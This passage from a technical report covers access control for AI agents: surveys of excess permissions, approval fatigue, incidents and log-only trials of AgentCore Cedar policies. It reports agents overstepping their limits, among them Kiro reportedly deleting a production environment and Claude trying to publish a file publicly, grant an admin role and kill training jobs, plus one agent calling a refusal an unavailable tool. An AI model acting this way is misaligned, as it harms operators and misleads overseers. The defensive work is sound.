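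The researchers would also make three unannounced changes during the second day: add a `delete_customer` tool, replace the gateway so that its identifier changes, and remove the role from some users' login tokens. For each, they would record whether agents lost access, whether a check stopped working, and how long the team took to notice and repair the fault.

Such a study would need roughly 80 teams, 40 in each group, if 60% of teams that enforce immediately lock out their agents and a cautious start halves this to 30%. That sample would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting 80 teams for two days would be expensive, so the researchers could first run the exercise with AI coding agents as the administrators to find unclear instructions and faulty test cases. Human teams would still be needed to estimate how often people make these mistakes.

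## Surveys, usage studies and incidents: why permissions become too broad

A default-deny engine blocks little when its permits are broad. In most of the experiments, researchers or models had fitted the rules to the tasks. But working teams often grant more access than a task needs, because narrow permissions take longer to write and stop people's work when they are wrong.

### How much excess access organisations report

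The most direct way to measure excess access is to compare the permissions an agent holds with those it uses. If G is the set of permissions granted and U the set used over some period, then

excess share = |G \ U| / |G|

If the shop's agent is allowed to call 17 tools but calls only five in three months, 12 of its 17 permissions, or 71%, are excess. This figure slightly overstates the problem, since some permissions exist for rare events such as a product recall. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* describes a study by the company Oso and Cyera Research of how permissions are used. The study covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, or about 1,500 per worker, but it measured people, not agents.

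For agents, the evidence comes mainly from surveys of managers and security staff. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, examined how organisations manage agents' identities and permissions. The Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* Nearly three-quarters agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. This figure reflects opinions about agents in general and doesn't measure the share of agents with excess access. The Alliance suggests that agents get too much access because they often work under a person's account or a shared service account and inherit all its permissions.

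Managers may not know that their agents have too much access. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Cequence, the security company that sponsored the survey, says the other two-thirds rely on broad standing permissions, which they review periodically, rarely or never.

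A larger survey, published by the security company Illumio, covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% had let AI take over decisions and actions that still needed a person's approval a year earlier. This figure measures delegation rather than excess access, because some of those decisions may be harmless. The answers also depended heavily on how a question was worded. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

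Illumio's respondents also chose their two main controls for AI, and explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, at 25%. Yet *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. The format of the question may explain part of what Zorz presents as a contradiction. If everyone chose two of seven options, the average share would be 29%, so 25% would be only slightly below average. A team could also have a list of permitted actions and still name two other controls as its main ones.

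#### Reports of agents going too far

Respondents to several surveys reported whether an AI agent had exceeded its limits. These surveys include the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the agent security company Zenity commissioned, and the EMA survey, whose figure TechInformed reported.

| Source and sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
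|---|---|---|
| Lagonsin, on Illumio's survey | An agent or tool connected to systems without security approval | 26% |
| | AI accessed data it should not have reached | 24% |
| | AI produced or triggered an unauthorised action | 24% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Agents exceeded their intended permissions | 53% |
| TechInformed, on EMA's survey for Cequence | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |

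Illumio's and EMA's figures are closer than they look. Illumio's three items can overlap, so the share of organisations with at least one of them could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. EMA's 65% combines the 29% of organisations where there was a measurable impact with the 36% where somebody caught the problem before it did material harm.

The surveys don't separate two ways an agent can exceed its "intended permissions". If a gateway enforces its rules on every call, this can happen only when a rule is broader than its author intended. If nothing enforces the limits, the agent may have ignored an instruction in its prompt. Default-deny fixes the second problem but not the first. Enforcement seems to be uncommon. In another survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, only 11% of respondents automatically block an action that exceeds an agent's scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% only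 require the action to be logged.

The companies behind these surveys sell products that restrict or monitor access, so they benefit from alarming answers. Their numbers aren't necessarily false, but this interest affects which questions they ask and which results they publicise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* covers a poll of just over 200 US infrastructure security leaders by Teleport, another security vendor. The headline implies that excess access causes the incidents, but heavier AI use could lead to both, and organisations that check carefully may find more of both. The poll also counted chat-based operations and compliance automation as AI, so its results do not apply only to agents.

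### How approval becomes a habit

Coding agents provide better evidence because their makers can record what users do. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. This was default-deny with a person in place of the policy engine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

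#### What developers report

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how often each developer approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% answered "often" or "very often". This figure is high partly because it counts anyone who gave either answer for any of the seven types. The highest share for a single type was 36%, for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. The lowest was 21%, for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

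Approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They recruited volunteers, most of them in the United States, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and rushed answers. The percentages may therefore not hold for developers in general, but comparisons within the group are still informative.

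Those comparisons suggest that neither diligence nor knowledge of the risks stops developers from approving actions without close review. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often did this, compared with 43% of those who did not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve.

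How much autonomy developers gave their agents also depended more on the developer than on the work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. If each member of a team sets an agent's permissions alone, the limits will largely follow personal habits, which is a good reason to write the rules together.

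Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of these said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

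#### What usage records and a test add

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of them, only one percentage point fewer than someone who approves everything without reading. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan may contain more to object to than a single command, but the gap also suggests that people do read when there is something substantial to judge.

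A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

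The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. The study also supported Anthropic's decision to replace most prompts with auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action; the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with how habits usually form. Nearly every prompt is harmless, so users who approve without reading save time and almost never suffer for it. They may then approve a dangerous prompt the same way, because it looks like the others.

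In auto mode, a model judges each action, rather than written rules denying actions by default. Auto mode seems safer than manual approval in real sessions too. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode ones. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so part of the difference may have other causes.

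#### From approving often to approving everything

People who tire of permission prompts can write a rule that approves a whole class of commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, with a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`. Together, these two groups had given the agent almost unlimited access to the shell. They make up nearly half of active users if the percentages are shares of all active users, or about a quarter if they are shares of the people with rules.

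An interpreter rule that allows any Python command allows nearly anything, because Python can delete files, read passwords or send data over the network. This is easy to miss because the rule looks like permission to use one program. A gateway has the same weakness if one of its tools accepts free-form code or database queries. For example, a permit for `run_query` could expose every order in the database, though it may look as narrow as a permit for `get_order`.

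Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

Asking people to write their own rules does not necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than having users approve each action or having a model review actions automatically. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. A human then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

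An approval rule protects the shop's money only while requests are rare enough for somebody to read them. If 3% of 400 daily refunds exceed $500, a supervisor sees 12 requests a day. If the shop lowered the threshold to $50 and half of all refunds exceeded it, the supervisor would see 200 and would probably soon approve them by reflex, so the lower threshold could protect the shop less even though it looks stricter. Refunds that nobody should ever issue need to be denied outright rather than sent for approval.

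### From a blocked task to a wildcard

Too many refusals can lead to broad permissions, just as too many prompts can. The best evidence predates agent gateways and concerns human administrators of ordinary computer systems. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators repair a system that has wrongly refused somebody access. A correct repair allows only the expected access, but in 38.1% of the cases the repair introduced a security misconfiguration. Many of these came from trial and error by administrators who had misunderstood the cause of the refusal.

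The rate for agent gateways could be higher or lower, since rules and error messages have changed since 2017, but the difficulty is the same. Shen, Shan and Zhou explain in *Multiview* that an administrator must restore legitimate access quickly while making sure the change does not allow too much. Checking this requires knowledge of the whole system, which the person on duty may not have.

Suppose the shop starts enforcing its rules and the agent can no longer handle returns. A manager wants the backlog cleared by five o'clock that day. An engineer finds that the rules deny `get_order` and adds a permit. The agent then gets one step further before the rules deny `check_stock`, and after that `create_label`. The engineer discovers the missing permits one at a time, because the agent can't reach a later step until the earlier ones work. If a return needs six missing permits, and each takes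 15 minutes to write, review and test, the narrow repair takes an hour and a half, while the permit-all baseline takes 15 minutes.

When an engineer fixes an error by broadening a permit, nothing fails afterwards, so there is little sign that the permit is now too broad. A permit that is too narrow produces an error within minutes and somebody complains, but one that is too broad can go unnoticed until an attacker or a mistaken agent uses it. The same thing happens with IAM, where a wildcard on the execution role ends the errors at once.

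Teams usually mean to tighten the permissions later. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that a new agent's permissions are hard to define and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made the agent useful. He said organisations therefore postpone the restrictions until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells such restrictions, but his explanation fits the survey's finding that 62% of respondents agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

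A broad permit can be a reasonable emergency measure if it is certain to end. The engineer can record an owner and an expiry time when creating it, and schedule a job to delete it. Existing forbids also offer protection. If the shop already has forbids for `delete_customer` and for refunds by trainees, a permit-all rule written in a hurry on Friday afternoon will not allow either action. Those few forbids are worth writing before the first day of enforcement, while nobody is under pressure, even though default-deny makes them seem redundant.

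### Incidents involving excess access

An incident shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs, because companies may keep failures private and nobody publishes the number of uneventful sessions for comparison. Incidents are most useful for checking whether a specific rule would have changed the outcome.

#### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, was unavailable in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The outage lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Kiro*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the AI's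 output had reportedly not gone through the approval normally required for human workers' changes.

Amazon disputed the account. It called the interruption extremely limited and attributed it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It wrote that the fault was a misconfigured role and could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and denied that a second event mentioned in the press had affected AWS.

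The two accounts disagree about how far the agent was at fault, but both are consistent with a role that had too many permissions. Default-deny alone would probably not have helped. AWS IAM already denies by default, so if this was an ordinary IAM role, a rule must have allowed the deletion. A rule that let the role update the environment but not delete it could have prevented this. So could a rule forbidding all deletions in production, provided the agent could not reach production by another route.

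A prompt to the user seems to have been insufficient. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, an AWS spokesperson said, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Either somebody approved the action, or Kiro did not ask, presumably because somebody had changed the setting. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. An equivalent gateway rule would permit a deletion only after a second person had approved it for that specific environment, as the shop's rule does for large refunds.

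#### Three near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic describes three cases from inside the company in which auto mode stopped Claude. It chose them to illustrate the feature's success, so they don't show how often the classifier fails. In each case the agent went too far in a different way, and each needs a different rule.

In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Under default-deny, if the only upload permit covers the internal drive, the engine blocks the upload to the public site, even if nobody thought of that site when writing the rules. This works only if the agent has no general shell or open internet connection through which it could publish the file anyway.

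In another case, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A rule that checks only the tool's name would have allowed this, because granting a role was the task. The permit has to restrict the argument as well, as in this example for an invented tool:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
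  action == AgentCore::Action::"Cloud___grant_role",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"ops-gateway"
)
when { context.input.role == "billing-read-only" };
```

If the agent has to grant several roles, the condition can list them. The list should leave out any role that allows changing the gateway's rules or granting further roles, since the agent could use such a role to escape the restriction.

The remaining case is harder to prevent with a simple permit. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An agent that manages such jobs needs to stop some of them, so the rules cannot deny the action altogether. A permit could cover only the current user's jobs, if a trusted component supplies the owner's name. A temporal rule could also refuse more than, say, ten deletions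 an hour.

That limit would fail if the tool accepted a pattern such as "all pods whose names begin with `train`", because one call could then delete every matching pod but count only once. The tool's developer would need to limit it to one job per call, or pass the number of affected jobs to the policy engine for the rule to check.

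## Trial runs: logging decisions before enforcing them

A team that finds missing permits only after enforcement starts may rush to grant far too much access. A log-only trial can reveal many of these gaps earlier, because the engine evaluates real requests while agents keep working. But a trial that logs no denials doesn't show that every necessary permit is in place, because the result depends on which other rules were active and which tasks came up.

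### Two switches with the same name

AgentCore has log-only settings for the whole engine and for each rule. The `mode` field in the gateway's configuration sets the engine to `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY`. Each rule's `enforcementMode` is `ACTIVE` by default but can be set to `LOG_ONLY`. According to AWS, the engine computes its decision only from the active rules.

| Engine | Rule | Does the rule affect the engine's decision? | Does the gateway act on the decision? | Suitable use |
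|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Active | Yes | Yes | Normal operation |
| Enforce | Log-only | No | Yes, using the active rules | Trying one new rule beside an existing set |
| Log-only | Active | Yes | No | Trying a whole set of rules |
| Log-only | Log-only | No | No | Trying a change to a set that is still on trial |

To try a complete set of rules, a team should leave the rules active and set only the engine to log-only. A cautious team might set both to log-only, which would not interrupt any agent but would spoil the trial. With no active permit, the engine's decision on every call would be deny, whatever the trial rules contain.

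When trialling a whole set, the team counts the engine's denials. Classmethod, which tested the December 2025 preview, found each decision recorded in the trace attribute `aws.agentcore.policy.authorization_decision` and charted over time in AWS's monitoring console. When trialling a single rule, the team instead counts the decisions that the rule would have changed.

Teams can easily monitor the wrong attribute during a trial run. HKU SPACE's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* recommends putting the engine in log-only mode for two weeks and monitoring `aws.agentcore.policy.log_only_decision_flipping_policies`. By AWS's definitions, that attribute covers only rules individually set to log-only. If a team leaves its rules at the default setting, the attribute should stay empty even if the engine would deny half of all calls.

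### When zero changed decisions misleads

Let A be the set of active rules and D(A, r) the decision they give on request r. A trial rule t changes the decision if

D(A ∪ {t}, r) ≠ D(A, r)

The metric `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts requests whose outcome would have changed if the trial rule had been enforced. `LogOnlyMatches` counts every request on which the trial rule fired, whether or not enforcing it would have changed the outcome. AWS calls `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` the key signal for promoting a rule to active, and writes that a sustained zero means promotion "will not block current traffic".

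That statement is true when one rule is added to the current active set. Adding a forbid can only turn allows into denies, and adding a permit can only do the reverse. The changed decisions counted for a trial permit are therefore calls that agents would gain, so the count can't be used to detect a lockout. AWS's definitions also imply that a count of zero can be misleading in the following three situations, although these are inferences and not test results.

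#### A trial forbid with no active permit

Suppose the shop creates all its rules in log-only mode, including the mistyped forbid that blocks refunds below $1,000 instead of above it. With no active permit, the engine already denies every refund, so the forbid's count of changed decisions is zero. Once the shop activates the whole set, the forbid blocks every refund the permits were supposed to allow.

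If the agents make 400 refunds a day, the forbid matches about 400 requests a day but changes no decisions, so something else must already be denying them. The shop should activate the permits before trying the forbid, with the engine itself in log-only mode so that nothing stops working.

#### A narrow trial permit under an active permit-all

A team that started with the permit-all baseline from HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* will eventually want to replace it with narrow permits. Trying those permits in log-only mode while the baseline is still active doesn't test the replacement. The baseline already allows every call, so the log will show zero changed decisions. This correctly indicates that adding the permits is harmless, but the risk lies in removing the baseline.

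A trial forbid that covers everything outside the narrow permits can measure that risk. If the shop intends to allow only order lookups and refunds up to $500, the forbid is:

```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action,
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
unless {
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___get_order" ||
  (action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund" &&
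   context.input.amount <= 500)
};
```

Suppose that in one day agents make 400 refunds, of which 12 exceed $500, and send 150 emails. The trial logs no changed decisions for the narrow permits. It logs 162 for the forbid, made up of the 12 large refunds and the 150 emails. From the emails, the shop can see that it forgot to write a permit for `send_email`.

This method can undercount if a condition reads information that may be missing, because Cedar ignores a forbid policy that causes an error. The trial forbid policy therefore needs the same checks for missing tags as any other rule.

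#### A permit and a forbid on trial together

The engine compares each trial rule with the active rules but not with other trial rules. Suppose the shop's only active refund permit stops at $500. It tries a permit that lets managers refund up to $1,000, together with a forbid meant to block gift-card refunds above $500. The forbid's author leaves out the gift-card condition. A manager's $700 refund then gives these results:

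| Rules applied | Decision |
|---|---|
| Active rules only | Deny |
| Active rules and the trial permit | Allow |
| Active rules and the trial forbid | Deny |
| Active rules and both trial rules | Deny |

If managers request 40 such refunds during the trial, the log shows 40 changed decisions for the permit and none for the forbid. The shop would expect promoting both policies to allow these refunds without blocking any other requests. After promotion, the refunds are still denied because the forbid overrides the permit.

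Only a permit and a forbid can interact this way. Two trial forbids together block exactly the requests that either would block alone, though adding their counts may count some requests twice.

AWS's analysis tool can find the joint effect without any traffic, by comparing the current set with the complete proposed one. In this example it would show that the two sets treat refunds identically, alerting the shop to the mistake. It can't estimate how often a difference would affect real work, so the two methods complement each other. The shop could also run the whole proposed set as active rules in a log-only engine.

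A zero can also come from missing data. The engine sometimes finishes only part of its log-only evaluation, and the results for that request may then omit rules. `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete` reports this, so the shop should check it before accepting any zero.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose each request independently has a probability p of being wrongly denied. The chance of seeing no wrong denials in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean trial, at 95% confidence, comes from setting that chance to 5%:

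(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 requests with no wrong denials, the true rate of wrong denials is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 3 is approximately −ln 0.05. At 400 refunds a day, the shop would need seven and a half days to log that many requests. A rate of 0.1% would still mean one wrong denial every two or three days.

For an agent that makes 20 calls per task, a 95% chance of finishing without a false denial requires a false-denial rate of at most about 0.26% per call. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes roughly 1,170 logged calls with no false denials. A single false denial raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of calls logged. If the team edits the rule, the count starts again, because the earlier calls tested a different rule.

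The bound applies to the trial's overall mix of requests, not to each tool separately. If only 30 of the 3,000 requests used `create_label`, the rate of wrong denials for that tool could be as high as 9.5%. Requests are also rarely independent. If the 3,000 calls came from 150 tasks, and all the calls in a task tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 150, which gives a bound of 2%.

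Somebody also has to read the denials, because many will be correct, such as the denial of a $700 refund that lacks approval. HKU SPACE suggests looking at the users with the most denials, since frequent denials often mean a rule is too strict. They may also mean someone has hijacked the user's agent, so the team should look at the calls before loosening the rule.

A trial logs only the tasks that occur during it, however many requests it records. A two-week trial with a random start date has about a 47% chance of including a given day of the month, so it will miss a month-end job more often than not. A month-long trial would catch that job but could miss a quarterly one. Listing the rare tasks, such as a product recall or the monthly accounts, and running each one during the trial is quicker than waiting for them to occur.

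The cost of evaluation is no reason to end a trial run early. HKU SPACE quotes $25 per million authorisations, so authorising 12,000 refunds in a month would cost 30 cents.

### Trials of guardrail and temporal rules

Log-only mode is particularly useful for guardrail rules, because their thresholds depend on the scores from real traffic. AWS suggests starting with a threshold such as 0.7 and collecting scores for days or weeks. The team then labels a sample of prompts as harmless or malicious and chooses the threshold that best separates them.

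AWS says in one place that the rule produces a score for every request, but in another that the `ConfidenceScore` metric covers only rules that matched. If the second description is right, a trial with a threshold of 0.7 records no scores below 0.7, so it can't show how many more requests a threshold of 0.65 would block. AWS's example lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 in the same command that activates the rule. Starting the trial with a very low threshold avoids the problem.

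Temporal rules can also run in log-only mode, but a trial may disrupt live work. AWS requires a session identifier on every request and makes no exception for trial rules, so calls without one may start to fail. Switching a rule from log-only mode to enforcement is an update, so it probably ends open sessions as other updates do.

The history recorded in log-only mode may differ from the history under enforcement. In log-only mode, a call that the rules would deny runs anyway, which fits neither of AWS's definitions of a `response` and an `error` event. If the engine records the call as a response, a rule that requires this call before a later one will appear to work in the trial and then fail under enforcement. A team can check for this by running the same short sequence of calls in both modes on a test gateway.

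### What the agent would have done next

A log-only run cannot show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた*, by レオナ, describes a small demonstration that enforced its rules from the start. The agent had been told to report any refusal, but when an order over the spending limit was refused, it described the problem as an unavailable tool.

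This gap also makes later log entries in the same task less reliable. Suppose the rules would deny an agent's third call. In the trial that call succeeds, and the agent uses the result in calls four to ten. Under enforcement the agent might have stopped, retried or taken another route, so those later calls might never have happened. The first denial in each task is therefore the most reliable, and the number of tasks with at least one denial is a better forecast than the total number of denials.

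It is also unclear whether the gateway filters tool lists in log-only mode. AWS's guide to log-only testing implies that no tools are hidden, because the gateway does not act on the engine's decisions in this mode. However, AWS mentions no exception for log-only mode when it describes how tool lists are filtered. Classmethod's test does not settle the question, because its script called the refund tool by name without requesting a list.

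A quick test would show whether the gateway filters the tool list in log-only mode. The team attaches an engine with no rules to a spare gateway, sets the engine to log-only, and requests the list. If the list is empty instead of showing every tool, the gateway does filter, and a trial could take tools away from working agents.

If log-only mode shows every tool, a trainee's agent may try `process_refund` during the trial and produce a denial in the trace. Enforcement removes the tool from the list, so the agent may never try it. Denials would then fall even if trainees' agents completed less work. The shop should therefore compare completed tasks as well as denials before and after the switch to enforcement.

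### Observing first or enforcing at once

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* also recommends testing in log-only mode before enforcing the rules, but gives no figures on how many faults this catches. The disadvantage is that the gateway allows every call during the trial, including those the rules are meant to block.

How much risk log-only mode adds depends on what was in place before. If agents have used a gateway for a year with no policy engine, two more weeks of observation leave the risk unchanged. But for a new agent with powerful tools, log-only mode would expose those tools to live requests with no rules in force. Few people depend on a new agent, so enforcing the rules from the start causes little disruption, and its developers see how it handles refusals.

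For a gateway already in use, a rough calculation can help decide whether to run a trial first. Suppose untested rules would wrongly refuse 2% of the shop's 400 daily refunds, and staff would spend ten minutes processing each one by hand. At $30 an hour, those eight refunds would cost $40 a day in staff time. Leaving the tool open during a trial would cost the same if it led to one $5,000 loss every 125 days. If the shop expects such losses more often than that, it should enforce the refund rules immediately.

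That comparison assumes the rules mostly work. A complete lockout would send all 400 refunds to staff and cost about $2,000 a day, so the shop should rule one out before enforcing the rules, which takes a few tests rather than a long trial. For order lookups that expose no personal data, open access does little harm, so logging first is the better choice.

A trial also needs an end date. Without one, the team may keep postponing enforcement while everyone assumes that the rules are protecting them.

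### A staged order

The shop can combine both approaches by testing quickly, observing for a limited time and enforcing first where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

1. **Check the execution role.** It needs the three policy permissions that AWS lists. Log-only mode can hide a missing `GetPolicyEngine`, so the check should include one permitted call in enforce mode on a test gateway that uses the same role.

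2. **Run known-allow and known-deny tests.** The calls that must succeed include an order lookup, a $500 refund by a support worker and every step of the rare tasks. The calls that must fail include a $501 refund and any refund by a trainee. In log-only mode, the calls that should fail still run, so these tests need a dummy payment service or they will pay out real money.

3. **Log decisions on live traffic.** The team puts the engine in log-only mode, leaves the rules active and turns on tracing. It sets the length of the trial in advance from the sampling bound, then sorts each denial into correct and mistaken.

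4. **Enforce on irreversible tools.** For the shop, these are refunds and emails. The engine's mode covers the whole gateway, so the shop has to separate the tools through its rules. It switches the engine to enforce with strict permits for refunds and emails, and one generous permit that names the remaining tools. Any stricter limits planned for those tools run as trial forbids.

5. **Enforce on the rest.** The shop promotes the trial forbids one at a time, leaving a day or more between them so that it can tell which one caused a problem. Once they have run without trouble, it adds narrow permits, removes the generous one and then deletes the forbids that are no longer needed.

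The shop should write its rollback procedure before step 4. If a newly enforced forbid rule blocks legitimate work, an administrator can return it to log-only with one `update-policy` command and leave every other rule in force. If a permit is too narrow, the fix is a wider permit with an expiry date, because setting a permit to log-only would block even more.

The shop should return the whole engine to log-only mode only as a last resort. Doing so unblocks everything, including refunds and emails, and requires the kind of gateway update that deleted mgbec's interceptors. If the shop has to do it, it should resend the full saved configuration and block the refund tool another way, such as by switching it off in the payment system.

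The procedure also needs a clear trigger, agreed before any incident. AWS recommends alarms for sudden increases in authorisation failures. Hidden tools produce no failures, so the shop should also set an alarm on the number of refunds completed per hour. If that number falls by half after a promotion, the administrator reverses the promotion before looking for the cause.
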